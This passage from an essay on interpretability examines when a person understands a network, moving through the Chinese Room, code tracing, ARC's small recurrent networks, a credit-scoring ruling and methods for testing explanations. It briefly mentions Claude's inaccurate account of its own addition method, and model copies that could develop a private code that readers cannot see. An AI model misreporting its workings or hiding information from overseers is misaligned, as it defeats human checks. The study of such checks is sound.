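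Nobody in the story carries out the whole procedure, so the story is weaker evidence than the Chinese Room about what one person could learn from doing so. But unlike Searle's example, it includes a mistake. A bored student leaves early, and the last word of the translation comes out as "ekkedt" instead of "effort". Anyone who could read the output would have noticed, but the people passing numbers along had no way to. Similarly, someone following steps on paper will carry on after getting a result of 1.4 unless they know that the result is supposed to be a fraction of the text.

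Searle asked whether the person understands Chinese, whereas interpretability researchers ask whether the person understands the procedure. Someone can understand a sorting procedure without knowing whether the numbers are weights or prices. The second premise is therefore too strong if it requires knowing everything the symbols refer to. It is more plausible if it requires knowing what the intermediate results represent within the task, for example that a number is the smallest found so far. In the Chinese Room, Searle doesn't know even this much. He might notice that he is comparing a question with part of the story, but he couldn't tell that he is checking whether somebody ate.

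### The size of the rule book

Another reply is that the Chinese Room persuades people only because they forget how big it would be. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino simplify the room to a library that lists a suitable response to every possible message. They assume a vocabulary of 1,024 words and allow 50 words for the message and the state of the conversation, which gives 1,024⁵⁰, or 2⁵⁰⁰, possible sequences. Because most of these are nonsense, they reduce the total to 2⁴⁹⁸, which is still far more than the number of particles in the universe. They conclude that no real computer could work this way, and that the room is irrelevant to Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

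Their correction for nonsense is wrong. They assume that ordinary text is redundant enough to compress to a quarter of its length. Compressing it that much divides the exponent by four, not the number of sequences, and leaves 2¹²⁵ sequences, or about 4 × 10³⁷. That is still far too many entries for any library, but it is well below the number of particles in the universe, usually put at around 10⁸⁰. On the same assumptions, the library would need more entries than there are particles once the messages reached about 110 words.

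A more serious problem is that the calculation applies only to a lookup table. Searle's original room contains rules for manipulating symbols, and he says that his argument holds for any program. Language models now hold conversations using a fixed set of weights, so a program for the room doesn't have to be impossibly large, although a person running even GPT-2 small by hand would need about 39 years per token.

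Van Emden and Vellino are more convincing about chess endgames, where a complete lookup table is feasible. One published table, for king and pawn against king, has 98,304 entries. Building on Michie's idea of the human window, they call such a table executable but not intelligible. They call a short program that searches every line of play to the end intelligible but not executable.

Other programs fall in between. They group positions by features a player would recognise and give each group either a move or a goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. If the goal is nearby, the program has to search only a few moves ahead. Van Emden and Vellino argue that such programs also make the best use of limited memory and processing. Shrinking a huge table requires finding something that many positions have in common, which is often a concept that a person can use.

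Size is therefore relevant but not decisive. A procedure short enough for a person to carry out is more likely to contain such concepts than a table with millions of entries. But van Emden and Vellino treat being executable and being intelligible as separate requirements, so they don't claim that the first guarantees the second.

### Tracing code and saying what it does

Programming teachers deal with the same distinction when they ask students to trace a program, which means working out its result line by line, or to explain its purpose in plain English. Xie and colleagues, whose tracing strategy raised beginners' scores, included these three steps in a practice problem:

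```
z = x
x = y
y = z
```

A student can correctly trace code that uses z to swap x and y without noticing the swap. If x starts at 1 and y at 2, the student only has to work out that z becomes 1, x becomes 2 and y becomes 1. The trace is even less helpful if x and y both start at 2, because neither value appears to change.

Researchers including Raymond Lister and Mike Lopez have compared students' reading, tracing and writing skills since the 2000s. Hassan, Cunningham and Zilles, in *Evaluating Beacons, the Role of Variables, Tracing, and Abstract Tracing for Teaching* (2023), report that students who are good at explaining code also tend to be good at tracing and writing it, which suggests that the skills draw on similar knowledge. They also note that a student who can trace a program may not understand its purpose. The correlation allows for many exceptions and doesn't show which skill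 comes first.

Hassan and colleagues interviewed beginners as they tried to explain programs of 4 to 20 lines with uninformative variable names. When a student got stuck, the interviewer suggested one of several techniques. Tracing with actual numbers helped students who had misread a line or had mistaken the code for a familiar pattern. It worked best when they chose an input that might disprove their current guess. Asking students to identify the most important line, or to classify each variable as, say, a counter or a temporary store, rarely helped. Asking what each variable was for helped because it led them to work out how the relevant lines fitted together.

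Students also benefited from abstract tracing, which uses symbols or ranges instead of particular values. If x starts as A and y as B in the three-line example, z becomes A, x becomes B and y becomes A. This trace takes no more steps than the one with numbers, but it covers every input and makes the swap obvious.

These interviews had no control group, so they can show how a technique helped particular students but not how often it would help others. *On Students' Usage of Tracing for Understanding Code* (2023), another interview study, has the same limitation. It found that some struggling students could explain a program correctly once an interviewer suggested tracing it. Others traced it incorrectly because they misunderstood the programming language, or chose inputs that revealed too little.

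Xie and colleagues go further and call tracing a necessary precursor to writing and debugging code. The interviews support the weaker claim that tracing is a good way to correct a mistaken idea of what a program does. Experienced programmers often guess a program's purpose and then look for familiar patterns that confirm the guess, so they may not need to trace every program they understand. But they did learn to trace at some point, and the interviews can't show whether they could have become experts without it.

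### Networks that fit on a page

If size were the only obstacle to understanding a procedure, a network small enough to run by hand should be easy to explain. In early 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC's researchers have spent the most time on a group of recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and must give the position of the second largest.

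The table below covers three of these networks. The number of steps includes every multiplication, addition and comparison needed to run the network itself by hand, and each step is taken to last ten seconds.

| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | Steps by hand | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 23 (4 minutes) | Fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 111 (19 minutes) | More or less understood |
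| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 5,247 (15 hours) | Not understood |

The smallest network's weights, with instructions for using them, meet the illustrative limits for a hand-executable explanation. They fit on one page, take fewer than 50 steps to apply, and always give the same output as the network because they specify the same computation. They are therefore an explanation under the bounded definition, even though someone could apply them repeatedly without learning why they work.

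ARC also gives a hand-built version of this network that is always right and whose weights are all 1 or −1. Its two neurons, A and B, both start at zero. For each number in the list, the new value of A is B − A plus the number, and the new value of B is A − B minus the number. Negative results become zero. At the end, the score for the first position is A − B and the score for the second is B − A.

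| For the list 3, 5 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| After reading 3 | 3 | 0 |
| After reading 5 | 2 | 0 |

The first position scores 2 and the second −2, so the network picks the first. This is correct, since 3 is the second largest of the two numbers.

ARC's explanation of the trained version covers all inputs at once. The difference between the two scores is always one positive coefficient times the first number minus another positive coefficient times the second, and there are only six cases, depending on the signs and relative sizes of the numbers. In four of them, the larger coefficient is the one that guarantees a correct answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,000, so the network can go wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same. ARC uses this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

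Someone running the network on paper to find its error rate would work for more than a month without a break before they could expect to see a single mistake. Each run adds one example, whereas ARC's argument derives the rate from the weights. ARC calls a result derived this way a mechanistic estimate, and judges an explanation by whether it produces a good one.

ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by adding up the coincidences that the explanation takes for granted. For the smallest network these come to about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for which coefficient is larger in four of the cases, and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. ARC considers this network fully understood because training plausibly needed about that much selection to find these weights. Checking every case separately is impractical for larger networks, since the number of cases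 grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, but is less sure that the result is complete.

The researchers have not fully explained the network with 432 weights. They found approximate roles for five of its 16 neurons. One holds the largest number seen so far, not counting the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with the maximum of the list, in two cases leaving out one earlier number. From these roles the researchers worked out a method and used it to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But their network has 22 neurons, and they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to them. The trained network's other 11 neurons are mostly too densely connected to read in the same way,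 and small errors in the approximations add up.

Readers of ARC's post have since made some progress. In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, one gives a formula that closely predicts the values of four neurons from the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that removing almost any neuron badly damages accuracy, and that the network seems to encode its answer differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first. Neither had a complete explanation when they posted. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk at the end of August, Hilton (2026) still described such networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

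ARC's standard is stricter than what most people mean by understanding. Someone who knew the roles of all 16 neurons would understand a good deal about the network even if they couldn't calculate its accuracy. The researchers may also just need more time. Still, anyone can already run this network by hand in a weekend, and all its weights fit on a single page, but that hasn't been enough to explain how it finds the second-largest number.

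### A credit score before the Court of Justice

A practical version of the same question arises under European data protection law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes an important decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what that includes. A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

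An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended something close to a hand-executable explanation. The expert said the company should disclose the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The woman could have used these to recalculate the score herself. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that the woman could check whether the company had described the rule accurately.

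The EU's judges ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form the person can understand, even if the system is complex. A company can't meet this obligation through "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" or "the detailed description of all the steps", because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

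The ruling is relevant here because the judges start from what the customer needs the explanation for. She has a right to contest the decision, and to do that she needs to know which facts counted against her and what would have made a difference. Recalculating the score would confirm the company's arithmetic, but it might not tell her either. The ruling is about what companies owe their customers, so it can't settle what understanding is. It also doesn't rule out every formula. A score that adds up five whole numbers might be concise and intelligible enough by itself, although the judges didn't consider such a case.

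The words "actually applied" also imply that an easy-to-follow explanation would not be enough if it described a different procedure. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was short and easy to understand, but apparently didn't account for the decision. The Court said that if the Vienna court confirmed a difference between the result the company had given the woman and the result of the actual profiling, the company must explain that difference.

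### Meanings and changes

A person who only executes the steps of the hand-built network for two numbers is missing an explanation of why they work. After the first number, A − B equals that number, whether it is positive or negative. After the second, A holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and B holds the amount by which the first exceeds the second, with any negative amount replaced by zero. The two scores are therefore the difference between the numbers and its negative, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score.

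Someone who knows this can predict the effect of many changes without repeating the calculation. Adding 100 to both numbers does not change the scores. Doubling both numbers doubles the scores but does not change the answer, while swapping two unequal numbers reverses it. A person who knows only the update rules has to run the network again each time. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people who had just worked through a small neural network did no better than guessing when one input changed.

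So besides carrying out the procedure, the person should know what the intermediate quantities stand for and be able to predict what a change will do without rerunning everything. Making such predictions tests whether they know what the quantities stand for, because people can repeat a label without being able to use it. It can also reveal a network's weaknesses. For example, someone who knows that the bracket circuit compares the fraction of opening brackets with a threshold can predict, without calculating any averages, that a long enough list will make it give the wrong answer.

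These additions also need evidence. The two accounts of the XOR network gave its internal values different meanings, yet both passed their tests, so a usable set of meanings isn't necessarily the only correct one.

A follower of Searle could object that someone might also answer questions about changes by rote, using a second rule book that lists the effects of changes such as adding 100 to both numbers or doubling them. Van Emden and Vellino's point about size is more effective here than it was against the original room, because the second rule book needs an entry for every kind of change, and the kinds are endless. Even a book that covered only which of ten inputs had changed, and not by how much, would need 1,023 entries. The explanation "The scores are the difference between the two numbers" is one sentence, and a person who quickly answers unfamiliar questions with nothing else to consult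 is almost certainly using its meaning.

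## Whether understanding requires being able to carry out the procedure

A person who doesn't know the bracket circuit's threshold can predict that a long enough nested list will cause the network to make a mistake, but not whether 20 tokens is long enough. They fail the hand-execution test because they can't work out the output for a particular list, yet they know something true and useful about how the network goes wrong. If that counts as understanding, a person can understand a network's behaviour without being able to carry out the procedure behind it.

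### Seeing consequences without calculating

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks published a theory of this kind in 2005, and de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues give its current form in *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026). In this account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it using an intelligible theory, and the explanation is consistent and fits the evidence. A theory is intelligible to them if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations". De Regt and colleagues treat this condition as sufficient but not necessary, and think it suits quantitative theories best. According to *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024), Werner Heisenberg proposed something similar in 1927. In his view, physicists understand a theory when they can think through its experimental consequences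 qualitatively in all simple cases and have checked that it contains no contradictions.

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, adopted the criterion because they could apply it to what scientists can do, without inspecting their methods. For example, if a computer discovered an excellent battery material, the discovery would not count as understanding unless chemists could use the principle behind it in other contexts without computation.

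*Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (Kitajima, 2025) summarises De Regt's own example, Ludwig Boltzmann's reasoning about gases. A gas consists of molecules in constant motion, and its pressure comes from their collisions with the walls of its container. In a hotter gas the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. This reasoning doesn't require following any individual molecule. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and writing down the speed of each one once, at ten seconds each, would take over half a million times the age of the universe.

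This looks like understanding without execution, but it depends on what the person has to work out. Nobody can calculate where every molecule will go, but calculating the pressure is easy. A molecule of mass $m$ and speed $v$, bouncing straight back and forth between walls a distance $L$ apart, transfers momentum $2mv$ at each hit and hits the same wall every $2L/v$ seconds. Its average force on that wall is therefore $mv^2/L$. For $N$ molecules moving in all directions in a volume $V$, the pressure is

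$$p = \frac{N m \overline{v^2}}{3V}$$

where $\overline{v^2}$ is the average squared speed. A person can do this sum in a few minutes, so the explanation of the pressure is hand-executable after all.

A better counterexample is a simulation, described by de Regt and colleagues, of a black hole tearing a star apart. Price and colleagues ran it to find out why some of these events emit visible and ultraviolet light. In the simulation, a bubble of gas forms around the disrupted star, and the bubble's surface is the right temperature to emit this light. Astrophysicists who grasp this can explain the signal, but they could never run the simulation by hand. On de Regt's account, understanding the simulation means seeing which assumptions produced which results, and even the people who wrote its equations may not see this at first. An explanation can therefore be good in this sense and still fail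 the hand-execution test.

The theory treats understanding as a skill. De Haro and de Regt's *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?* (2018) describes a student who correctly answers that the greenhouse effect causes global warming but can't apply this knowledge to specific cases, and so knows the cause without understanding how it works. De Haro and de Regt add that strict rules or algorithms can't replace the skills scientists need for building models. An effective procedure is almost the opposite of such skills, since it has to work for a person who exercises no judgement.

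One objection is that the criterion is too easy to meet. *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's book on the theory, points out that just-so stories seem to meet it. Claude's inaccurate account of adding by carrying the one is an example, since anyone who knows school arithmetic can see its consequences. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) argues that the crucial condition is a theory's intelligibility, not its truth. De Regt could still reject Claude's story by requiring an explanation to fit measurements made inside the network as well as its outputs, but the criterion would then need the same internal checks as a hand-executable explanation.

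### What would happen if things were different

James Woodward's interventionist account ties explanation to experiments rather than skills. On this account, one thing helps to explain another if changing the first, while leaving everything else alone, would change the second. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) summarises the requirement as "patterns of counterfactual dependence", meaning facts about what would have happened if things had been different.

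Being able to calculate a result isn't the same as explaining it. The standard example is a flagpole and its shadow. Given the angle of the sun, a person can calculate either length from the other. But a taller pole would cast a longer shadow, while the shadow lengthens toward evening without any change in the pole. So the pole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the other way round. According to the review, De Regt accepts that shadows do explain heights in some contexts.

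*A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) proposes using what-if questions to test whether people understand a theory or a device. A person can often answer such questions about a network without being able to calculate its output. For example, someone who knows about the "type of quotation mark" value that Gao and colleagues changed can usually make a model switch to the other mark. But to know which mark the model would have written without the change, they have to run the model or know some other rule. Similarly, when two switches control the same light, a person at one of them knows that pressing it will change the light but can't tell from its position whether the light is on.

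*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) gives an example in which the change is to the input. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, can mistake an apple for a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook say the discovery made the mistake easy to explain and predict, whereas ordinary reliability tests had not revealed it in advance. But knowing that such neurons exist isn't enough to calculate how large the label has to be to cause the mistake.

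Interventionist explanations can therefore also be good despite failing the hand-execution test, at least for someone who wants to control a network or anticipate a type of failure. They may include little about the steps between an intervention and its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) makes the same point about medicine, where a randomised trial can establish that a drug helps patients recover without showing how it works.

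### What an idealised explanation leaves out

The kinetic theory of gases deliberately uses false assumptions. University of Texas at Austin's *Fundamental Assumptions* includes the assumptions that molecules have negligible volume and exert no forces on one another except when they collide. These simplifications, called idealisations, make the calculation manageable and cause only a small error for a gas at ordinary pressure. In a strongly compressed gas, the molecules' own volume matters and the simple formula becomes inaccurate.

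Philosophers disagree about whether leaving out details makes an explanation worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Michael Strevens holds that the explanation of an event should include only what made a difference to whether it happened. An explanation of why a window shattered shouldn't describe the path of every splinter. Carl Craver asks for more detail. He calls the Hodgkin-Huxley model of nerve impulses a "mechanism sketch" because it gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane without specifying the molecular mechanism that opens them. Craver's critics reply that omitting detail can improve an explanation, or at least do no harm.

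The gas example supports both sides to some extent. In *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, Woodward notes that it would be trivial to say only that a gas consists of colliding molecules and that its behaviour somehow results from this. Similarly, "the network multiplies its input by its weights" is true but explains almost nothing. Statistical mechanics textbooks make general assumptions about the distribution of molecular speeds and the forces in collisions, then derive the gas's behaviour from them. Woodward values such explanations partly because they show that a great many starting conditions would have led to the same outcome. A complete record of one gas's collisions wouldn't show that, and neither would working through a network's calculation on a single input.

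Idealisation usually makes an explanation easier to execute. It is more likely to reduce the explanation's agreement with the network than to prevent execution, as when the Mary-and-John procedure ignores the heads that lower the right answer's score. The bounded definition already allows for this through its tolerated error rate. Idealisation makes hand execution fail only when it removes something the person needs, such as the bracket circuit's threshold.

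Erasmus and colleagues would say that an explanation nobody can follow is still an explanation. They argue that a valid deduction stays valid when someone adds more premises, although it may become harder to understand. On their view, interpreting a network means turning one explanation of it into another that people understand better. Hand execution would then measure how usable an explanation is, not whether it explains the network.

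### Learning a concept from examples

People also learn things that nobody has written down as a procedure. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach four top grandmasters some of what had been learned by AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activations for concepts that seemed to be missing from human games but that another network could learn, and collected positions that illustrated each one. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. They did better after studying the examples, though with only four players, practice or easier positions could account for part of the improvement.

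None of the grandmasters received a procedure for calculating AlphaZero's moves. If they learned the concepts, they gained the kind of skill that de Regt describes, because they could recognise what followed from an idea in new positions. But a grandmaster might find the same move as AlphaZero in a different way, for instance by working out a familiar human reason for it from an example. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can learn something about chess from AlphaZero than that they can learn how AlphaZero chooses its moves.

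### Behaviour with no short procedure

Some behaviour can't be reduced to a short procedure. Suppose a language model can give the birth years of 100,000 people. The years have some regularities, since most well-known people were born fairly recently, but no rule gives a person's birth year from their name. At 50 entries to a page, the list fills 2,000 pages. Most large tables can't be shortened much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than large tables. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be described in a string more than ten bits shorter.

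Someone can understand how a model recalls these facts without knowing the facts, just as they can understand how to use a phone book without memorising the numbers. If the model finds a person's name, retrieves the year stored with it and copies that year to the output, those three steps explain the recall. Someone with a list of the names and years can find a year in about 17 comparisons. It therefore seems fair to apply the limit on the amount of paper only to the instructions for using such a list, and not to the list itself.

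But an exemption for tables could allow nearly any explanation, since a large enough table can reproduce any network on a finite range of inputs. The exemption is reasonable only when the entries are separate facts. Thompson's table of chess endgames wouldn't qualify, because its moves follow from the rules of chess and players wanted to know the strategy behind them. The learned matrix in the sorting program wouldn't qualify either, because its 22,500 entries mostly encode one idea, "the next larger number".

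### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Networks might also contain structure that people can't grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine uses with those people already understand. People may be able to learn some of the others with effort and good teaching, as the grandmasters apparently did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if it matters to the machine's behaviour and nobody can translate it into terms that people understand.

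Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts are not a serious obstacle. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains "implicit explanatory knowledge" of a certain complexity, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. The principle doesn't imply that a memorised list of birth years can be shortened, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi are mainly interested in networks that have learned general patterns.

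They offer no argument that the principle is true, and leave it to others to define the complexity classes precisely. They want a result for understanding similar to computational universality, the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other given enough time and memory. But computational universality already covers hand execution, because a person with unlimited time and paper can run any program. The conjecture has to require more than that, since otherwise someone could satisfy it by multiplying GPT-2 small's weights by hand for 39 years.

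The strong principle is also less demanding than the bounded definition, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people sufficient time, memory devices, cognitive tools and good, concise explanations. The principle could therefore be true even if no large network had an explanation that a person could execute within an hour.

If even the weak form of the principle is false, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that mechanistic interpretability will face obstacles it can't overcome and that its researchers should consider working on something else. People would also have to live with technology built on knowledge that no human understands. If only the strong form is false, researchers could still explain most behaviour. That may not be enough for safety, because the dangerous behaviour could be in the part they can't explain.

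Some less ambitious work would still be possible in either case. Researchers might find an internal value that switches a behaviour off without being able to translate the concept it represents. Calculations involving an alien concept could even be written out as numerical instructions, which a person could follow correctly without understanding the concept.

### Why a claim about the algorithm needs a stricter test

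Defenders of hand execution can accept nearly all of this. Physicists understand gases and simulated stars, and Gao and colleagues learned something by flipping quotation marks. But the defenders argue that researchers often make a stronger claim, that they have found the algorithm the network uses. If they have, following its steps should produce the network's outputs, and researchers who can't state the steps completely enough for anyone to follow have not yet identified the algorithm.

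*Understanding Physics* (Hubert, 2021) argues, against de Regt, that knowing how something happens through the behaviour of its parts is a deeper form of understanding than knowing why it happens. It quotes Wesley Salmon's example of taking an old-fashioned watch apart and successfully putting it back together. Researchers passed a test much like Salmon's when they rebuilt InceptionV1's curve detectors from rules they had written themselves.

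De Regt's point about skill isn't a serious objection to this reply. Finding an explanation may take judgement that nobody can reduce to rules, but the explanation itself can still consist of rules. Mathematicians, for example, need insight to discover a proof, but someone else can check it line by line.

A claim about a network's algorithm must specify every step, however many there are. If the algorithm takes a million steps, a person's inability to carry it out doesn't make the claim false. That inability matters when researchers also say that their account makes the network understandable to people.

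### Executing one module at a time

Filan's nested pseudocode offers a possible compromise, in which people execute pieces of an explanation instead of the whole. The method for adding modulo 113 takes 1,694 steps, but scoring one candidate takes only 14 (five angles, five cosines and four additions), well within the illustrative limit of 50. Choosing the highest of the 113 scores takes another 112 comparisons, which three people could share by each finding the best score in a third of the list.

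Each person also needs to know how their piece fits into the rest, or they are in the same position as the people in Dneprov's stadium. A modular test therefore has two parts. In the first, a person receives a module's instructions and a real input to that module, and works out its output. In the second, a person receives the plan that connects the modules, with the modules' results filled in, and works out the next higher-level result. For modular addition, the plan is "score every candidate, then choose the highest", which is short enough for anyone to follow.

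A larger explanation might have ten main modules, each with ten parts, and ten subparts in each part. Together with the overall plan, this makes 1,111 pieces to test. Testing 60 at random would find at least one faulty piece about 95 per cent of the time if 5 per cent of them were faulty. If only one piece were faulty, the same sample would miss it about 95 per cent of the time.

Small mismatches between the modules and the network also add up, just as a person's mistakes do. If an input passes through 1,000 modules and any one error spoils the result, each module must be right about 99.995 per cent of the time for the explanation to be right 95 per cent of the time. This figure could be too strict, because real networks may tolerate some errors. Testing modules separately can't show whether they do, so researchers also need the cumulative check that Palumbo and colleagues recommend.

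The approach fails if a network doesn't divide into modules. ARC's researchers had this problem with the 432-weight network, where they couldn't interpret the 11 densely connected neurons.

### Executing a coarse version with a stated error

The other compromise is to predict something less detailed than the network's full output. Let $q(M(x))$ be the quantity that the explanation is about, such as the lead of one answer over another, and let $\delta$ be the largest acceptable difference. The requirement becomes

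$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\,|E(x) - q(M(x))| \le \delta\,\right] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

The gas explanation meets a requirement of this form, with pressure as the quantity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi support stating the error explicitly. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. Someone who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs a smaller error than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

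Researchers can score even an explanation without numbers by asking people to use it to compare inputs. Suppose a person knows about the bracket circuit's average but not its threshold. Given two nested lists with two opening brackets each, one of 8 tokens and one of 20, they can predict that the network is more likely to write too few closing brackets after the longer one. Researchers could count how often people rank such pairs correctly and compare the result with the 50% expected from guessing. This tests whether people can see consequences without exact calculation, as de Regt describes, and still requires them to commit to an answer.

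Both compromises allow researchers to give credit for partial understanding without calling it the algorithm. But a wrong explanation can pass a coarse test more easily. If $q$ is the answer to an addition problem, the Clock and the Pizza both match perfectly. If $q$ is the right answer's score, the Clock's formula gives 1.00 for 5 + 2 with one frequency, and the Pizza's gives 0.22. With a tolerance below 0.39, no network could match both formulas on that sum, so a researcher who claims to have found the Clock has to predict the scores at least that closely.

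## Explanations checked or executed by machines instead of people

A person needs about nine and a half hours to compute one sum modulo 113 by the adding network's method. A computer does the same arithmetic in a fraction of a second without skipping or repeating steps, and it can't fill in a missing step from general knowledge. Huang and colleagues relied on these properties when they measured match accuracy. Machine execution therefore keeps one useful requirement of the hand-execution test, that an explanation specify every step.

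Testing explanations by machine removes the limits on steps and paper, which kept a network's weights from counting as their own explanation. Researchers then need another way to tell an explanation from a copy of the network, or they have to leave that judgement to a person.

### Swapping internal activity

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced causal abstraction as a test for neural networks in 2021. The explanation is a small program or diagram of variables, together with a map from each variable to the part of the network that supposedly carries it. The test builds on the interchange interventions behind InterpBench:

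1. Run the network on one input, the base, with the part's activity taken from another input, the source.
2. Make the same change to the variable in the explanation, and work out the explanation's new answer.
3. Repeat this for many pairs, and count how often the network and the explanation agree.

In the invented network that chooses between Mary and John, the attention head might carry the variable "crossed-out name". When the head's output on the base prompt, "Mary John John to", is replaced with its output on the source prompt, "Mary Mary John to", the network outputs "John". The explanation also gives "John" when "Mary" is the crossed-out name, so this pair counts as a success. The share of pairs that succeed is called interchange intervention accuracy. Two different algorithms both scored 100 per cent on this measure in the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues.

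Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, tests an explanation by swapping activity inside the network in ways that should make no difference if the explanation is right. For each part of the network that the explanation covers, a computer randomly picks another input for which the explanation gives that part the same value, and inserts the part's activity from that input. Parts that the explanation ignores can receive activity from any input. The tester then measures how much worse the network performs.

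This exposes a weakness in the crossing-out procedure, which crosses out both names whether the input has three Marys and two Johns or two Marys and three Johns. According to the explanation, the head's outputs for these two inputs are interchangeable. But the network answers "John" to the first and "Mary" to the second, and swapping the head's outputs reverses both answers.

This kind of test can miss a subtler error. When "Mary" occurs once, the procedure crosses out "John" whether "John" occurs twice or three times. But the network gives "Mary" a probability of 60 per cent when "John" occurs twice and 70 per cent when it occurs three times, because the head passes on each name's share of the text. Swapping the head's outputs between the two inputs also swaps these probabilities, so average performance over the two inputs stays the same. A tester would have to compare the outputs input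 by input to notice the error.

Palumbo and colleagues object that both methods judge an explanation by what happens to the output. Neither directly compares the explanation's intermediate results with the network's.

### Checking every intermediate result

The axioms proposed by Palumbo and colleagues require comparing the explanation with the network after every piece, as well as testing the final answer. They applied these axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition in a list, such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂". The formulas had ten conditions and up to five variables, and the network was right on 99.76 per cent of them. According to the explanation, the first layer reads the conditions, and the second tries the 32 possible assignments and answers "satisfiable" if any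 of them works. A person could do the same with at most 320 checks, which would take about 53 minutes at ten seconds each.

For the first layer, the computer's translation matched the conditions on every test formula, counting "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same condition. The second layer uses 34 neurons that each respond to certain assignments, and the researchers described them in two ways. In the simple version, each neuron has a list of assignments and becomes active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other version uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to make a neuron less active.

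| Mismatch with the network | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 34 neurons | 31% | 18% |
| Final answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The percentages are the upper ends of 95 per cent confidence intervals. Someone who executed both versions by hand and compared only the answers would prefer the simple lists, even though they describe the neurons less accurately. The decision trees are also imprecise, since they get at least one neuron wrong for nearly a fifth of the formulas.

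The axioms don't test whether a person can read the explanation. Palumbo and colleagues want it to be readable, but they consider readability subjective and dependent on the subject, so they leave it to the analyst.

### Predicting activity from a description

Descriptions in words need a different test, because a computer can't run "responds to years in the 1980s" as a program. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a description of a neuron from passages of text with the neuron's activity marked on each token. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and new text, and had it predict the neuron's activity on each token. The score measured how closely the predictions followed the real activity. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

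Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turned this kind of scoring into a training method. They work with all the activity at one layer and one token, which is a vector $h$. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns $h$ into a few paragraphs of text. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and produces a vector $\hat{h}$. Training rewards both for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

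$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average vector, so a reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average would score 0. The researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the input text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description could score well without being readable, or without meaning what it appears to mean, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

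But a description with a high score can still contain false claims. The rate of false claims about the input was substantial and stayed roughly the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

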